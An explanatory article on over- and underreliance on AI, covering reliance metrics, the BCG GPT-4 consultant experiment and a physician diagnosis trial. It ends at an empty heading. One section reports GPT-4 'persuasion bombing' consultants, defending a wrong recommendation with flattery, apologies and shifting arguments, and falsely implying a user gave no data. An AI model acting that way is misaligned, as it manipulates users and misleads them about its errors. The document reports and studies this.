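# Overreliance and underreliance on AI at the edge of its competence

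## The two reliance errors and how they are measured

People who work with an artificial intelligence (AI) system can accept a false answer, which researchers call overreliance, or reject or fail to use an answer that would have helped, which they call underreliance. Both errors matter more now that AI systems outscore trained professionals on some tasks while still failing on others. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can score a diagnosis against a known answer.

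Both errors predate modern AI. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes a case of each. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

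Overreliance means following the AI when the person's own judgment, or more checking, would have done better. A common cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. Underreliance means rejecting, ignoring or failing to draw out AI help that would have improved the result. Failing to draw out help matters for chatbots in particular, because a user who never asks the useful question has no answer to reject or ignore.

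Appropriate reliance, the target between the two errors, means adopting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the available information allows. Without that last condition, the standard would require people to know things they had no way of knowing. A physician who follows well-supported advice that later turns out to be false has not necessarily relied on it badly.

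### Reliance is behavior, trust is an attitude

Reliance is whether a person adopts, adapts or ignores an AI's answer. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Lee and See distinguished the two because other factors, such as workload and self-confidence, affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but still run the process by hand because there is no time to switch it on. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) describe the reverse case, in which someone distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

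In an experiment from the same paper, two hundred people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI classifier. Half saw only the classifier's verdict, while the other half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. The two groups reported almost identical trust in the AI, 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale. But when participants had started with a wrong answer and the AI had the right one, those who saw highlighting switched to the AI's answer 39% of the time, compared with 30% in the other group. Measuring trust alone would have missed this difference, though it only just reaches statistical significance.

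### The competence boundary

A person should follow an AI when it is more likely than they are to be right about the case at hand. The competence boundary separates these cases from those where the person is more likely to be right. Its position depends on the person as well as the AI, so a case can fall inside it for a first-year resident and outside it for a specialist, even when the same model gives both the same answer.

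The edge of an AI system's competence is hard to see. People tend to judge an adviser's chances of being right by how hard the question feels. That works well enough between colleagues, since what one radiologist finds difficult another usually does too, but it is a poor way to judge a machine. A pocket calculator easily multiplies twelve-digit numbers but cannot tell a dog from a rat, which a small child can do. Which tasks are hard for an AI system depends on its design and training data, and they need not be the tasks people find hard. Researchers who studied management consultants named this uneven edge the "jagged frontier".

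The hotel reviews are a small example. Reading one takes no special skill, and most people would probably expect to have some feel for a fake. On their own, Schemmer and colleagues' participants got about 55% right, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier, a fairly simple statistical model, had an accuracy of 86%. (The two figures do not cover the same set of reviews, because the researchers deliberately showed participants many of the classifier's mistakes.)

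How well a person can work around the hidden limits of an AI's competence depends on the kind of errors it makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no detectable pattern, from systematic errors, which have one. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than the person on average, and never follow it if it is less accurate. For example, a person who is right half the time should always follow a system that is right 99% of the time. Judging case by case helps only when some errors are systematic, because only then can a person learn where to expect them. Even then, users need to have seen the pattern to benefit from it, and most start using an AI system without a list of its weak spots.

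### Two research traditions

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, meaning overreliance, from disuse, meaning neglect or underuse. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which designers cause when they set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs once in a thousand checks and the alarm goes off in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. About ten of every eleven alarms will be false. An operator who starts ignoring them is responding sensibly to experience, but will also ignore the alarm for a real fault.

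Lee and See then distinguished three aspects of how well trust matches what a system can do. Calibration is the match between trust and the system's capability. Resolution is how precisely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. Someone whose trust in an AI is right on average can still trust it too little inside the competence boundary and too much outside it, which in these terms is a failure of specificity.

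The experiments on people and algorithms were narrower, and mostly tested whether people rely on an algorithm too little, or more than they rely on another human. The best-known result of the first kind comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and forecast how well real business-school applicants had later done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Others made the forecasts themselves, saw both sets, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants would determine their bonus, which was a dollar for each close estimate.

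The model beat the humans in all five studies. Participants who had seen it perform were still less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform a person. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

Many later writers took this to mean that people dislike algorithms in general, which is not what the studies found. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human. Their own experiments put the same advice under different labels. In one, 202 people guessed a man's or woman's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved:

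weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who changes their estimate from 143 pounds to 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 0.45. Participants gave it that weight on average when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from other people. Researchers asked to forecast the outcome of one of these experiments expected the opposite. In a further experiment, professionals who regularly make forecasts gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

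*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a later meta-analysis, partly reconciles the two findings. It proposes that people's preference depends on how capable they think the AI is and whether the task seems to need personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan, the analysis covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. MIT Sloan also reports that people tended to prefer AI when they considered it more capable than humans and the task did not need personalization, as in forecasting a product's sales.

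A preference for or against algorithms does not show whether someone makes good decisions. In the algorithm-aversion studies, the model was the better forecaster throughout, and participants had to choose one forecaster for all ten cases. In the weight-guessing experiment, the advice was off by one pound. Relying on the algorithm was unlikely to lead to a bad decision in either setting, so the data could not show overreliance. Accident reports have the opposite bias because investigations begin with a failure. To measure both errors in the same people, researchers need a task in which the AI is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and they need to know what each person would have answered without it.

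### Four outcomes and two rates

In the usual design, a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and answers again. If each answer is either right or wrong, there are eight possible combinations. In four of them, the person's first answer and the AI's are both right or both wrong. Schemmer and colleagues leave these out and use only the other four, because when an AI confirms what someone already thought, nobody can tell whether that person relied on it.

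| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Two rates summarize the table. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, among those where the person was first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which the person kept their own answer, among those where the person was first right and the AI was wrong. Both run from 0 to 1, and a user who scored 1 on both would have relied perfectly. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach that score, because nobody can detect a random error.

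In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw no highlighting had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues interpret this as considerable underreliance combined with a good ability to resist wrong advice, but the second conclusion seems too generous. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of cases where they were initially wrong and it was right, and in 28.1% of cases where they were initially right and it was wrong. These similar rates suggest a general reluctance to change answers more than an ability to spot wrong ones. With highlighting, the two rates were further apart, at 38.9% and 30.6%.

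Studies report two rates because a single intervention can push them in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared several ways for an AI to justify its advice. Explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that only pointed to features of the case. They also produced a lower RSR than no explanation, by between 1.0% and 24.6%. The intervals are wide, but the pattern is what we would expect if examples persuade people whether the advice is good or bad.

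The measures have weaknesses. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that many real decisions do not include an independent first answer, because the AI's recommendation is on the screen from the start. Asking for a first answer may also change behavior, since people can become anchored to it. And the two rates cover only cases where the AI's answer reaches the person, so they leave out cases where the person never asked for help.

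Researchers have not settled on one way to measure these errors. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, ten of which used RAIR. An older convention, equally common in their sample, counts every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, even when the person was already wrong. This has some merit, since more checking might have corrected those errors, but it attributes to the AI's influence errors that the person would have made anyway. For readers interested in professionals, a bigger concern is that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants, often on tasks very unlike their own work.

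### Why agreement with the AI is a poor measure

Eight of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review report how often people's final answers match the AI's. This figure is much simpler to calculate, but it doesn't show which of the AI's answers people accepted.

Schoeffer and colleagues show that the same agreement rate can go with very different levels of accuracy. Suppose an AI makes ten binary decisions and gets seven right, and a person accepts seven of the ten, for an agreement rate of 70%. If the person accepts the seven right answers and overrides the three wrong ones, final accuracy is 100%, because overriding a wrong binary answer gives the right one. If the person accepts all three wrong answers and overrides three right ones, accuracy is 40%. Accepting seven at random gives an expected accuracy of 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

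The 58% is lower than the 70% the AI would have scored with nobody overseeing it. Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that a person who cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones will, on average, never do better than the AI alone, as long as the AI beats chance. Accepting too few answers also guarantees a lower score than the AI's. If the AI is 90% accurate, anyone who accepts fewer than 80% of its answers will score below it, however well they choose which ones to override.

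A measure of appropriate reliance can mislead if it pools cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong. If the AI is right more often than not, anything that makes people equally more likely to follow right and wrong advice will raise the pooled score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and the effect of explanations on following the advice was no different for right and wrong advice.

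### One hundred cases on each side of the boundary

In an invented example, a person and an AI each work through 100 cases inside the AI's competence boundary and 100 outside it. The person gets 75 right in each set, while the AI gets more right inside the boundary than outside it.

| | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 35 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 5 |
| Only the person right | 5 | 40 |
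| Neither right | 5 | 20 |
| AI alone | 90 | 40 |
| Person alone | 75 | 75 |

"AI alone" is the score of the model's unedited answers, with no user choosing among them. If people leave an answer unchanged whenever the AI shares it, and cases that both got wrong stay wrong, the final score inside the boundary is

70 + 20 × RAIR + 5 × RSR

and outside it is 35 + 5 × RAIR + 40 × RSR. The two rates are the same kind of quantity in both formulas, but their weights are very different. Inside, nearly everything rides on willingness to switch. Outside, it rides on willingness to hold firm.

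Suppose two users have fixed habits. The deferential user usually accepts the AI's advice, with a RAIR of 0.9 and an RSR of 0.3. The sceptical user usually keeps their own answer, with a RAIR of 0.3 and an RSR of 0.9.

| | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Deferential user | 89.5 | 51.5 |
| Sceptical user | 80.5 | 72.5 |
| Perfect reliance | 95 | 80 |

Deference does 9 points better than scepticism inside the boundary and 21 points worse outside it, so no fixed habit is best on both sides. The overall result depends on the mix of cases. With these numbers, the two users tie when 70% of cases fall inside the boundary, and deference does better only above that share. An experimenter who tested these two users on a set with 90% of cases inside would conclude that people should defer more, while one who tested them on an even split would conclude that people should defer less.

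Neither user would have learned of their error from the agreement rate. Suppose that when the user and the AI are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer. Outside the boundary, the deferential user's final answers then match the AI's in 87.5 of the cases, but the user scores only 51.5. Inside the boundary, the sceptical user matches the AI in 81.5 of the cases and scores 80.5. Much of the sceptical user's agreement is coincidence, since the user and the AI already agreed on 75 of those cases before either saw the other's answer. Even the share of correct advice that the sceptical user follows inside the boundary looks high, at 76 cases out of 90, although this user rejects the AI's help in 70% of the cases where it is needed.

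Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Neither user achieves it when cases inside and outside the boundary are scored separately. Inside the boundary, the deferential user comes closest, scoring half a point below the AI. Outside it, the sceptical user scores 2.5 points below what the same person would have scored without the AI. Over an even mix of cases, the sceptical user narrowly achieves complementarity, averaging 76.5 against 75 for the person alone and 65 for the AI alone, while the deferential user averages 70.5. Someone who deferred inside the boundary and resisted outside it would average 81, but would have to know which side each case was on.

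## Consultants using GPT-4 on tasks it could and could not do

The experiment behind the phrase "jagged frontier" compared consultants who used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, with colleagues who had no AI. It took place in 2023 at the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Each consultant worked either on developing a new shoe, which GPT-4 was good at, or on choosing the brand a company should invest in, which GPT-4 got wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4 improved the consultants' work on the shoe but made them less likely to pick the right brand. The article appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026, two and a half years after the first working paper.

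Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the frontier as the line between tasks where AI assistance improves people's work and tasks where it makes their work worse. They sorted the tasks by the quality of GPT-4's own output, which they tested beforehand. Their main result is therefore not true by construction, as it would be if they had sorted tasks by the effect on people's work. The consultants were free to ignore a bad answer, so one might not have made their work worse.

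### Two assignments and three groups

The 758 consultants made up about 7% of BCG's consulting staff below management level. They were early in their careers, at a firm that hires around 1% of applicants. The researchers randomly assigned 385 of them to the shoe assignment and the other 373 to the brand choice. Everyone first completed a similar assignment without AI as a baseline. Then, within each assignment, one group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and a third group had GPT-4 and about half an hour of training in how to prompt it.

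The consultants had good reason to try. BCG counted honest participation towards their annual bonus, withheld that credit from the bottom 5%, and told managers which consultants were in the top 20%. BCG does not reward consultants for finishing before a deadline, so they had little to gain by rushing.

The shoe assignment had 18 questions. Among other things, consultants proposed at least ten ideas for a shoe aimed at a neglected market, divided the market into segments, and drafted a press release. An executive at a large footwear company confirmed that the questions closely followed the company's own process. None of the questions had a single right answer, so business students scored the responses from 1 to 10.

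The brand assignment was a business case of the kind BCG uses in job interviews. The chief executive of Kleding, a fictional clothing company, wants to know which of its three brands (Kleding Man, Kleding Woman and Kleding Kids) to invest in to increase revenue. Consultants received a spreadsheet of financial results by brand and notes from interviews with company insiders. They wrote a memo recommending one brand and suggesting how to improve it. The spreadsheet seemed complete but suggested the wrong conclusion, and only a careful reading of the interviews revealed why. According to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026), GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews.

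The researchers deliberately made the case complex enough that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong, according to BCG's own account of the experiment, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023). A consultant could still find the right brand by working through the material or by prompting GPT-4 to reason more carefully.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
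|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe: questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand: right choice | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand: coherence of the memo (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

### Results on each side of the frontier

On the shoe assignment, GPT-4 raised quality by about 32% on average, and consultants completed more of the questions in less time. Those who had ranked in the bottom half on the baseline assignment improved by 31%, compared with 11% for the top half, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

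Across the two groups with GPT-4, 65% of consultants chose the right brand on the brand assignment, 19 percentage points fewer than in the group without AI. (BCG reports the drop as 23%, which is relative to the 84.5% who chose correctly without AI.) Candelon and colleagues report that skill protected consultants only partly, since even those who had ranked highest on the baseline assignment did 17% worse with GPT-4.

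The 19-point drop comes from a single case, which the researchers adjusted until GPT-4 failed at it. It therefore measures how much having GPT-4 hurt consultants' accuracy on a task where its first answer is wrong, not its effect on consulting work in general. The experiment did not measure how often such tasks come up in a consultant's week. The drop also can't be compared directly with the 32% gain on the shoe task, because the drop is based on the number of right answers and the gain on average marks out of ten.

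The result is strong evidence of overreliance, though. The group without AI showed that consultants could do the task, and those with AI did worse even though they were free to ignore its help. Consultants using GPT-4 still did better than its first answer, which was wrong, but worse than consultants working alone, so there was no complementarity.

The consultants were not asked for an answer before they used GPT-4, so RSR cannot be calculated person by person, but the group without AI can be used to estimate its upper limit. Because consultants were assigned to groups at random, about 84.5% of those with GPT-4 would probably have been right on their own, as in the group without AI. Only 65.2% were right with it. If GPT-4's advice was always wrong, their RSR was at most about 0.77 (65.2 / 84.5). It was lower if some people who would have been wrong alone got the right answer by prompting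 GPT-4 better.

How the damage came about is less clear. Some consultants may have read the interviews, formed a view and abandoned it when GPT-4 argued for a different brand. Others may have pasted everything into the chat and never read the interviews closely. The shorter working times fit the second explanation, but many participants told the researchers in informal conversations that they had found GPT-4's reasoning very convincing, which supports the first. Both count as overreliance, but a remedy for one might not help with the other. Getting consultants to read the interviews closely would not help those who already had, who need a better way to weigh GPT-4's argument against their own.

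### Polished wrong answers

The memos gave little sign of whether a recommendation was wrong. BCG consultants and business students graded each memo on clarity and persuasiveness without knowing which brand was right. Memos written with GPT-4 scored more than a point higher on average, and the advantage held when the recommendation was wrong. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that memos written with GPT-4 that made the wrong recommendation scored about 7 out of 10. Memos written without it that made the right recommendation averaged just under 6.

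This makes the quality of a memo's argument a less reliable cue for a manager reviewing it. In the group without AI, right memos averaged 5.95 and wrong ones 5.33, so a well-argued memo was somewhat more likely to be right, though the gap is rough because only 20 consultants in that group were wrong. GPT-4 raised the scores by 1.0 to 1.5 points, which is more than that gap. If a manager sent back the least coherent memos from a mixed pile, most would come from people who had worked without AI, and who were more often right. The memos written with GPT-4 would also arrive sooner, which would not make the manager suspicious, even though about 35% of them would be wrong, compared with about 15% of those written without AI.

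The consultant who used GPT-4 had the same problem at an earlier stage. People often judge a recommendation by the reasons given for it, which makes sense when the recommendation was based on those reasons. Candelon and colleagues point out that GPT-4 gave its recommendation first and wrote the rationale afterwards. It could presumably have written a decent case for either of the other brands. The assignment was in effect partly inside the frontier and partly outside it, because GPT-4 was good at writing a persuasive memo but bad at choosing which brand to recommend.

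If good writing can raise the marks of a wrong answer, it may also have raised the marks on the shoe assignment, where quality was entirely a matter of opinion. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues allowed for spelling and grammar mistakes, the benefit from GPT-4 barely changed. Design students with experience in footwear re-marked all 18 questions and found an even larger benefit, between 36% and 39%. But when graders with the same background judged individual shoe ideas for creativity alone, the benefit was only between 12% and 14%. These results do not conflict, because creativity is only one part of quality, but presentation may account for some of the larger gain.

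### A warning that did not protect

Consultants who received the prompting overview did worst of the three groups on the brand case, with 60% choosing the right brand, even though the overview covered GPT-4's weaknesses. Trainers explained the pitfalls of using GPT-4 for problem-solving, showed an example of it failing at reasoning, and cautioned the consultants against relying on it heavily. They also taught good prompting practice, which the consultants tried out on the baseline assignment they had just completed.

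The overview may have done harm, but this is uncertain. The 10.6-point gap between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level, so a gap this large would occur by chance in almost one experiment in ten if the overview made no difference. Any benefit was probably very small, because the reported significance level implies a 95% confidence interval from about 23 points of harm to about 1 point of benefit.

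Candelon and colleagues suggest that the training made consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. The other results fit this fairly well. On the shoe assignment, consultants who had received the training produced significantly better work (at the 5% level) than those who had only GPT-4. On the brand assignment, they spent about five minutes less than those who had only GPT-4. The training may have made people use GPT-4 more readily whatever the task, which would explain why it helped when GPT-4's output was good and hurt when it was bad. In the invented example of the previous section, that would be a move towards the deferential user.

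The experiment cannot test this explanation, because the overview combined a warning with half an hour of encouragement and practice. A warning alone might have worked better. The result still gives some reason to doubt that a short course will teach people to work around an AI's weaknesses. The physicians in a later trial of deliberately wrong advice had also received AI training.

### Whether consultants also used GPT-4 too little

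Candelon and colleagues describe their findings as a paradox in which people mistrust AI where it could help them most and trust it too much where it is not competent. The experiment supports only the claim about too much trust. Their evidence for mistrust is that consultants who edited GPT-4's drafts of the shoe answers more heavily tended to score lower, falling about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking for every 10% by which their final answer differed from the draft.

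This is a correlation among people who chose how much to edit. Someone who got a poor draft would have had more reason to rewrite it, and might have scored badly even after improving it. A better test would have graded GPT-4's unedited drafts alongside the edited versions. Editing a draft is also different from rejecting it. Almost every consultant with access to GPT-4 used it, and nobody measured how often they turned down a good suggestion. The shoe questions had no right answers, so a RAIR can't be calculated for them.

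Consultants may also have had a sensible reason to edit GPT-4's output. As a group, those with GPT-4 produced ideas that were 41% less varied than those of consultants without it, and a client who hires several consultants presumably wants them to propose different shoes. In practice, the editing added little variety.

Because no consultant worked on both assignments, the experiment cannot show one person making both errors. Dell'Acqua and colleagues preregistered the design, the outcomes and the main analyses, so they probably did not pick the comparisons to suit the results, but the preregistration did not mention a jagged frontier. The comparisons with the groups without AI are solid. The idea that the same workers misjudge AI in opposite directions, depending on the task, is a reasonable interpretation that needs other evidence.

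### How consultants questioned GPT-4's answers

BCG's platform recorded every prompt and reply. Steven Randazzo, a doctoral researcher at Warwick Business School, and several of the original researchers used these logs to study how the 244 consultants with GPT-4 worked on the brand case. Their analysis helps explain the first result but does not replicate it, because it covers the same people.

One of their papers focuses on 72 consultants who tried to check GPT-4's output by questioning it. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, GPT-4 typically responded to a first challenge by restating its recommendation with more statistics. If the consultant persisted, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, then a widening mix of arguments and appeals to credibility. One reply apologized for the confusion and suggested that the user had not supplied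 any financial data. The recommendation did not change. Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing".

The behaviour may have a simpler explanation than the campaign its name suggests. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning technology, objects that language models imitate how people respond when asked to validate an answer, which is what their developers built them to do. The practical lesson is much the same either way. A chatbot's confident defence of its answer adds little evidence, because it comes from the same system that made the mistake. A consultant would have learned more by reopening the interview notes. The researchers recommend checking outside the chat and also suggest using separate AI systems to criticize the first one's output, but the experiment tested neither approach.

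Downes also doubts that the brand case had a correct answer. This is a fair objection to any business case, since a clever student can often defend an unpopular option, but the results of the group without AI make it less persuasive here. Random guessing among the three brands would have led about a third of that group to the official answer, but 84.5% chose it. They may have shared a way of thinking that BCG had taught them. Even then, GPT-4 drew people away from a conclusion that their employer and most of their colleagues considered right.

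A second paper by Randazzo and colleagues sorts the 244 consultants by how they worked. About 60% were "cyborgs", who went back and forth with GPT-4 throughout the assignment. Another 14% were "centaurs", who did the analysis themselves and used GPT-4 for specific jobs. One centaur asked it how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. The remaining 27% were "self-automators", who handed over almost the whole assignment in one or two prompts. Of the self-automators, 44% accepted GPT-4's output without changing anything, according to *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, in which the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard summarizes the paper.

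Self-automators cannot account for all the wrong answers. Of the 244 consultants with GPT-4, 85 chose the wrong brand, and only about 66 were self-automators, so at least about 19 of the wrong answers, and probably more, came from people who had worked more actively. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) reports that some cyborgs asked GPT-4 to check its own work and were convinced by its confident justification of a wrong answer. Centaurs were the most accurate of the three groups.

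The centaurs' approach is probably the one to copy for a task like this. But the consultants chose their own way of working, and those who felt sure of their analysis may have seen no need to hand it to GPT-4. Nobody has shown that self-automators told to work like centaurs would do as well. On the shoe assignment, where GPT-4's drafts were good, it is unclear whether the change would help.

### The frontier since GPT-4

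These findings concern GPT-4 as of the end of April 2023. Models have improved greatly since then, and a current one would probably solve the Kleding case, which requires comparing a spreadsheet with a set of interview notes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues anticipated this, writing that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to which tasks are safe to hand over to AI today.

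The frontier has stayed uneven as models have improved. Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who in 2025 linked this unevenness to how developers train models. When a computer can check an answer automatically, as it can in much of mathematics and programming, developers can reward the model for getting it right, and the model improves sharply in and around those areas. Advice on which brand to invest in is harder to check, because the result may take years to appear and depends on many other things. The Kleding case could have taught a consultant to distrust AI whenever a spreadsheet and an interview disagree, which was right for GPT-4 but would probably now lead the consultant to reject good advice from newer models.

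## Physicians who had GPT-4 and did no better than those without it

The best-known evidence that professionals use AI too little comes from a trial of medical diagnosis, run later in the same year as the BCG experiment and with the same model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 25 physicians access to GPT-4 and compared them with 25 without it. The two groups scored about the same, while GPT-4 alone scored well above both.

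### Six patients in an hour

Of the 50 physicians, 26 were attendings and 24 were residents, who are still in training. Most practised internal medicine, and 29 of the 50 used chatbots less than once a month, if at all. Everyone could consult their usual references, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The group with GPT-4 received no training in prompting it.

Each physician had an hour to work through up to six vignettes, which are written descriptions of real patients' cases. Most finished about five. The vignettes came from a set of 105 that researchers have used since the 1990s to test diagnostic software. Nobody has ever published the set, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. Four physicians on the research team chose the six, avoiding cases that were too easy or very rare. They also removed giveaways, for example by replacing "livedo reticularis",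 the name of a telltale skin sign, with a description of a purple, red, lacy rash.

The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024) describes the one vignette that the researchers released as an illustration. A 76-year-old man has severe pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walks. The pain began a few days after doctors widened one of his coronary arteries with a balloon. He feels feverish and tired, and blood tests show new anemia and a build-up of waste that the kidneys normally clear. The diagnosis is cholesterol embolism, in which fragments of cholesterol break off from the wall of an artery and block vessels elsewhere.

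Naming the disease earned only a small share of the points. Physicians filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis was worth 1 point, and the final diagnosis was worth 2. The findings for each possible diagnosis were worth up to 2 points and the findings against it up to 2 more, so evidence accounted for 12 points, more than half of the total. Two physicians graded each case independently, without knowing whether the answers came from a physician with GPT-4, a physician without it or GPT-4 alone.

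| | Median score | Middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without GPT-4 | 74% | 63–84% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 66–87% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 82–97% |

Goh and colleagues estimate that access to GPT-4 added 2 percentage points to physicians' scores (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), after allowing for differences between physicians and between cases. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (interval 2 to 30).

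### How much the scores can show

The trial rules out a large benefit from access to GPT-4 but not a modest one. Goh and colleagues recruited enough physicians to detect a difference of 8 points, so they could easily have missed one of 4 or 5. Physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of reaching a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct. The confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 4.0, so the difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that GPT-4 was useless.

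The score for GPT-4 alone has a weaker basis. It comes from three runs through six cases, which the statistical analysis treats like a single participant who took the test three times. The researchers had also refined the prompt beforehand, following published advice, and included the whole vignette and all the questions. The 92% therefore reflects GPT-4's performance with a skillfully written prompt, and a physician typing a quick question might have received a much worse answer.

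Clinicians had also done a good deal of the diagnostic work before GPT-4 saw the cases. They had interviewed and examined each patient, ordered tests and clearly summarized the findings. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for letting GPT-4 diagnose patients without a physician.

For research on reliance, the biggest gap is that nobody recorded what the physicians thought before they consulted GPT-4. Underreliance has to be inferred from the fact that GPT-4 could produce better answers than the physicians did, yet access to it barely changed their scores. That inference is reasonable for the group as a whole, but an average effect near zero could also hide some overreliance, if GPT-4 helped some physicians and misled others. The average also doesn't show whether a typical physician saw the right answer and rejected it or never saw it.

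### Why they gained so little

Two members of the research team offered explanations to the press after reading the physicians' chat logs. Jonathan Chen, a physician and computer scientist at Stanford, noticed that many had used GPT-4 like a search engine, asking questions such as "Is cirrhosis a risk factor for cancer?" Only a fraction had realized they could paste in the whole case and ask for a full answer. Adam Rodman, an internist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, saw physicians stick to their own diagnosis when GPT-4 pointed out something that didn't fit. The Star reports these impressions without counts. The published paper discusses prompting and chatbot design, and does not attribute the result to physicians ignoring advice.

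Chen and Rodman describe failures at different steps. A physician may ask too narrow a question, so that GPT-4 never gives the right answer, or may see the right answer and still keep a wrong one. Both are underreliance, but RAIR counts only the second.

Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, used the chat logs to test the prompting explanation. They sorted cases by whether the physician pasted the whole vignette into GPT-4, pasted parts of it, summarized it, or typed short queries. They expected physicians who gave GPT-4 more of the vignette to score higher, but found no such pattern in 95 cases from the diagnosis trial or in 158 from a later trial of treatment decisions. Pasting the whole vignette was one of the two most common approaches, along with typing short queries. This seems to conflict with Chen's impression that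 few physicians thought to paste the whole vignette.

This counts against the simplest version of the prompting explanation. If pasting in the vignette produced an answer anywhere near GPT-4's 92% score, the physicians who did so made little use of it. However, Siden and colleagues did not check whether GPT-4's replies were correct, and a plain paste may have worked less well than the researchers' refined prompt. The physicians also chose how to use GPT-4. They may have pasted in the whole vignette when a case baffled them and looked up a single fact when they already knew the answer, which would hide any benefit of pasting.

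Interviews with 22 physicians, some of whom had never used a chatbot before, suggest that narrow questions do not always come from a lack of skill. One physician wanted GPT-4 to check an idea they already had, not to supply the diagnosis at the outset. Another disliked pasting in the case because it felt like outsourcing their thinking. Others shortened the case because they assumed that too much text would overwhelm the chatbot. One physician who had summarized cases later noticed that, when given the full text, GPT-4 picked up details they had glossed over. A physician with a firm first diagnosis has less reason to ask an open question, so the attachment to a first diagnosis that Rodman noticed may partly explain the narrow questions that Chen noticed.

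There is only weak evidence that experience with chatbots helped. Among physicians who used chatbots more than once a month, those with GPT-4 scored 5 points higher than those without it. Less experienced physicians gained nothing from GPT-4, but the confidence intervals are so wide that the two experience groups may not differ. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial on the same vignettes, provides a better test because it changed how physicians consulted the model.

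### When the model already has the case

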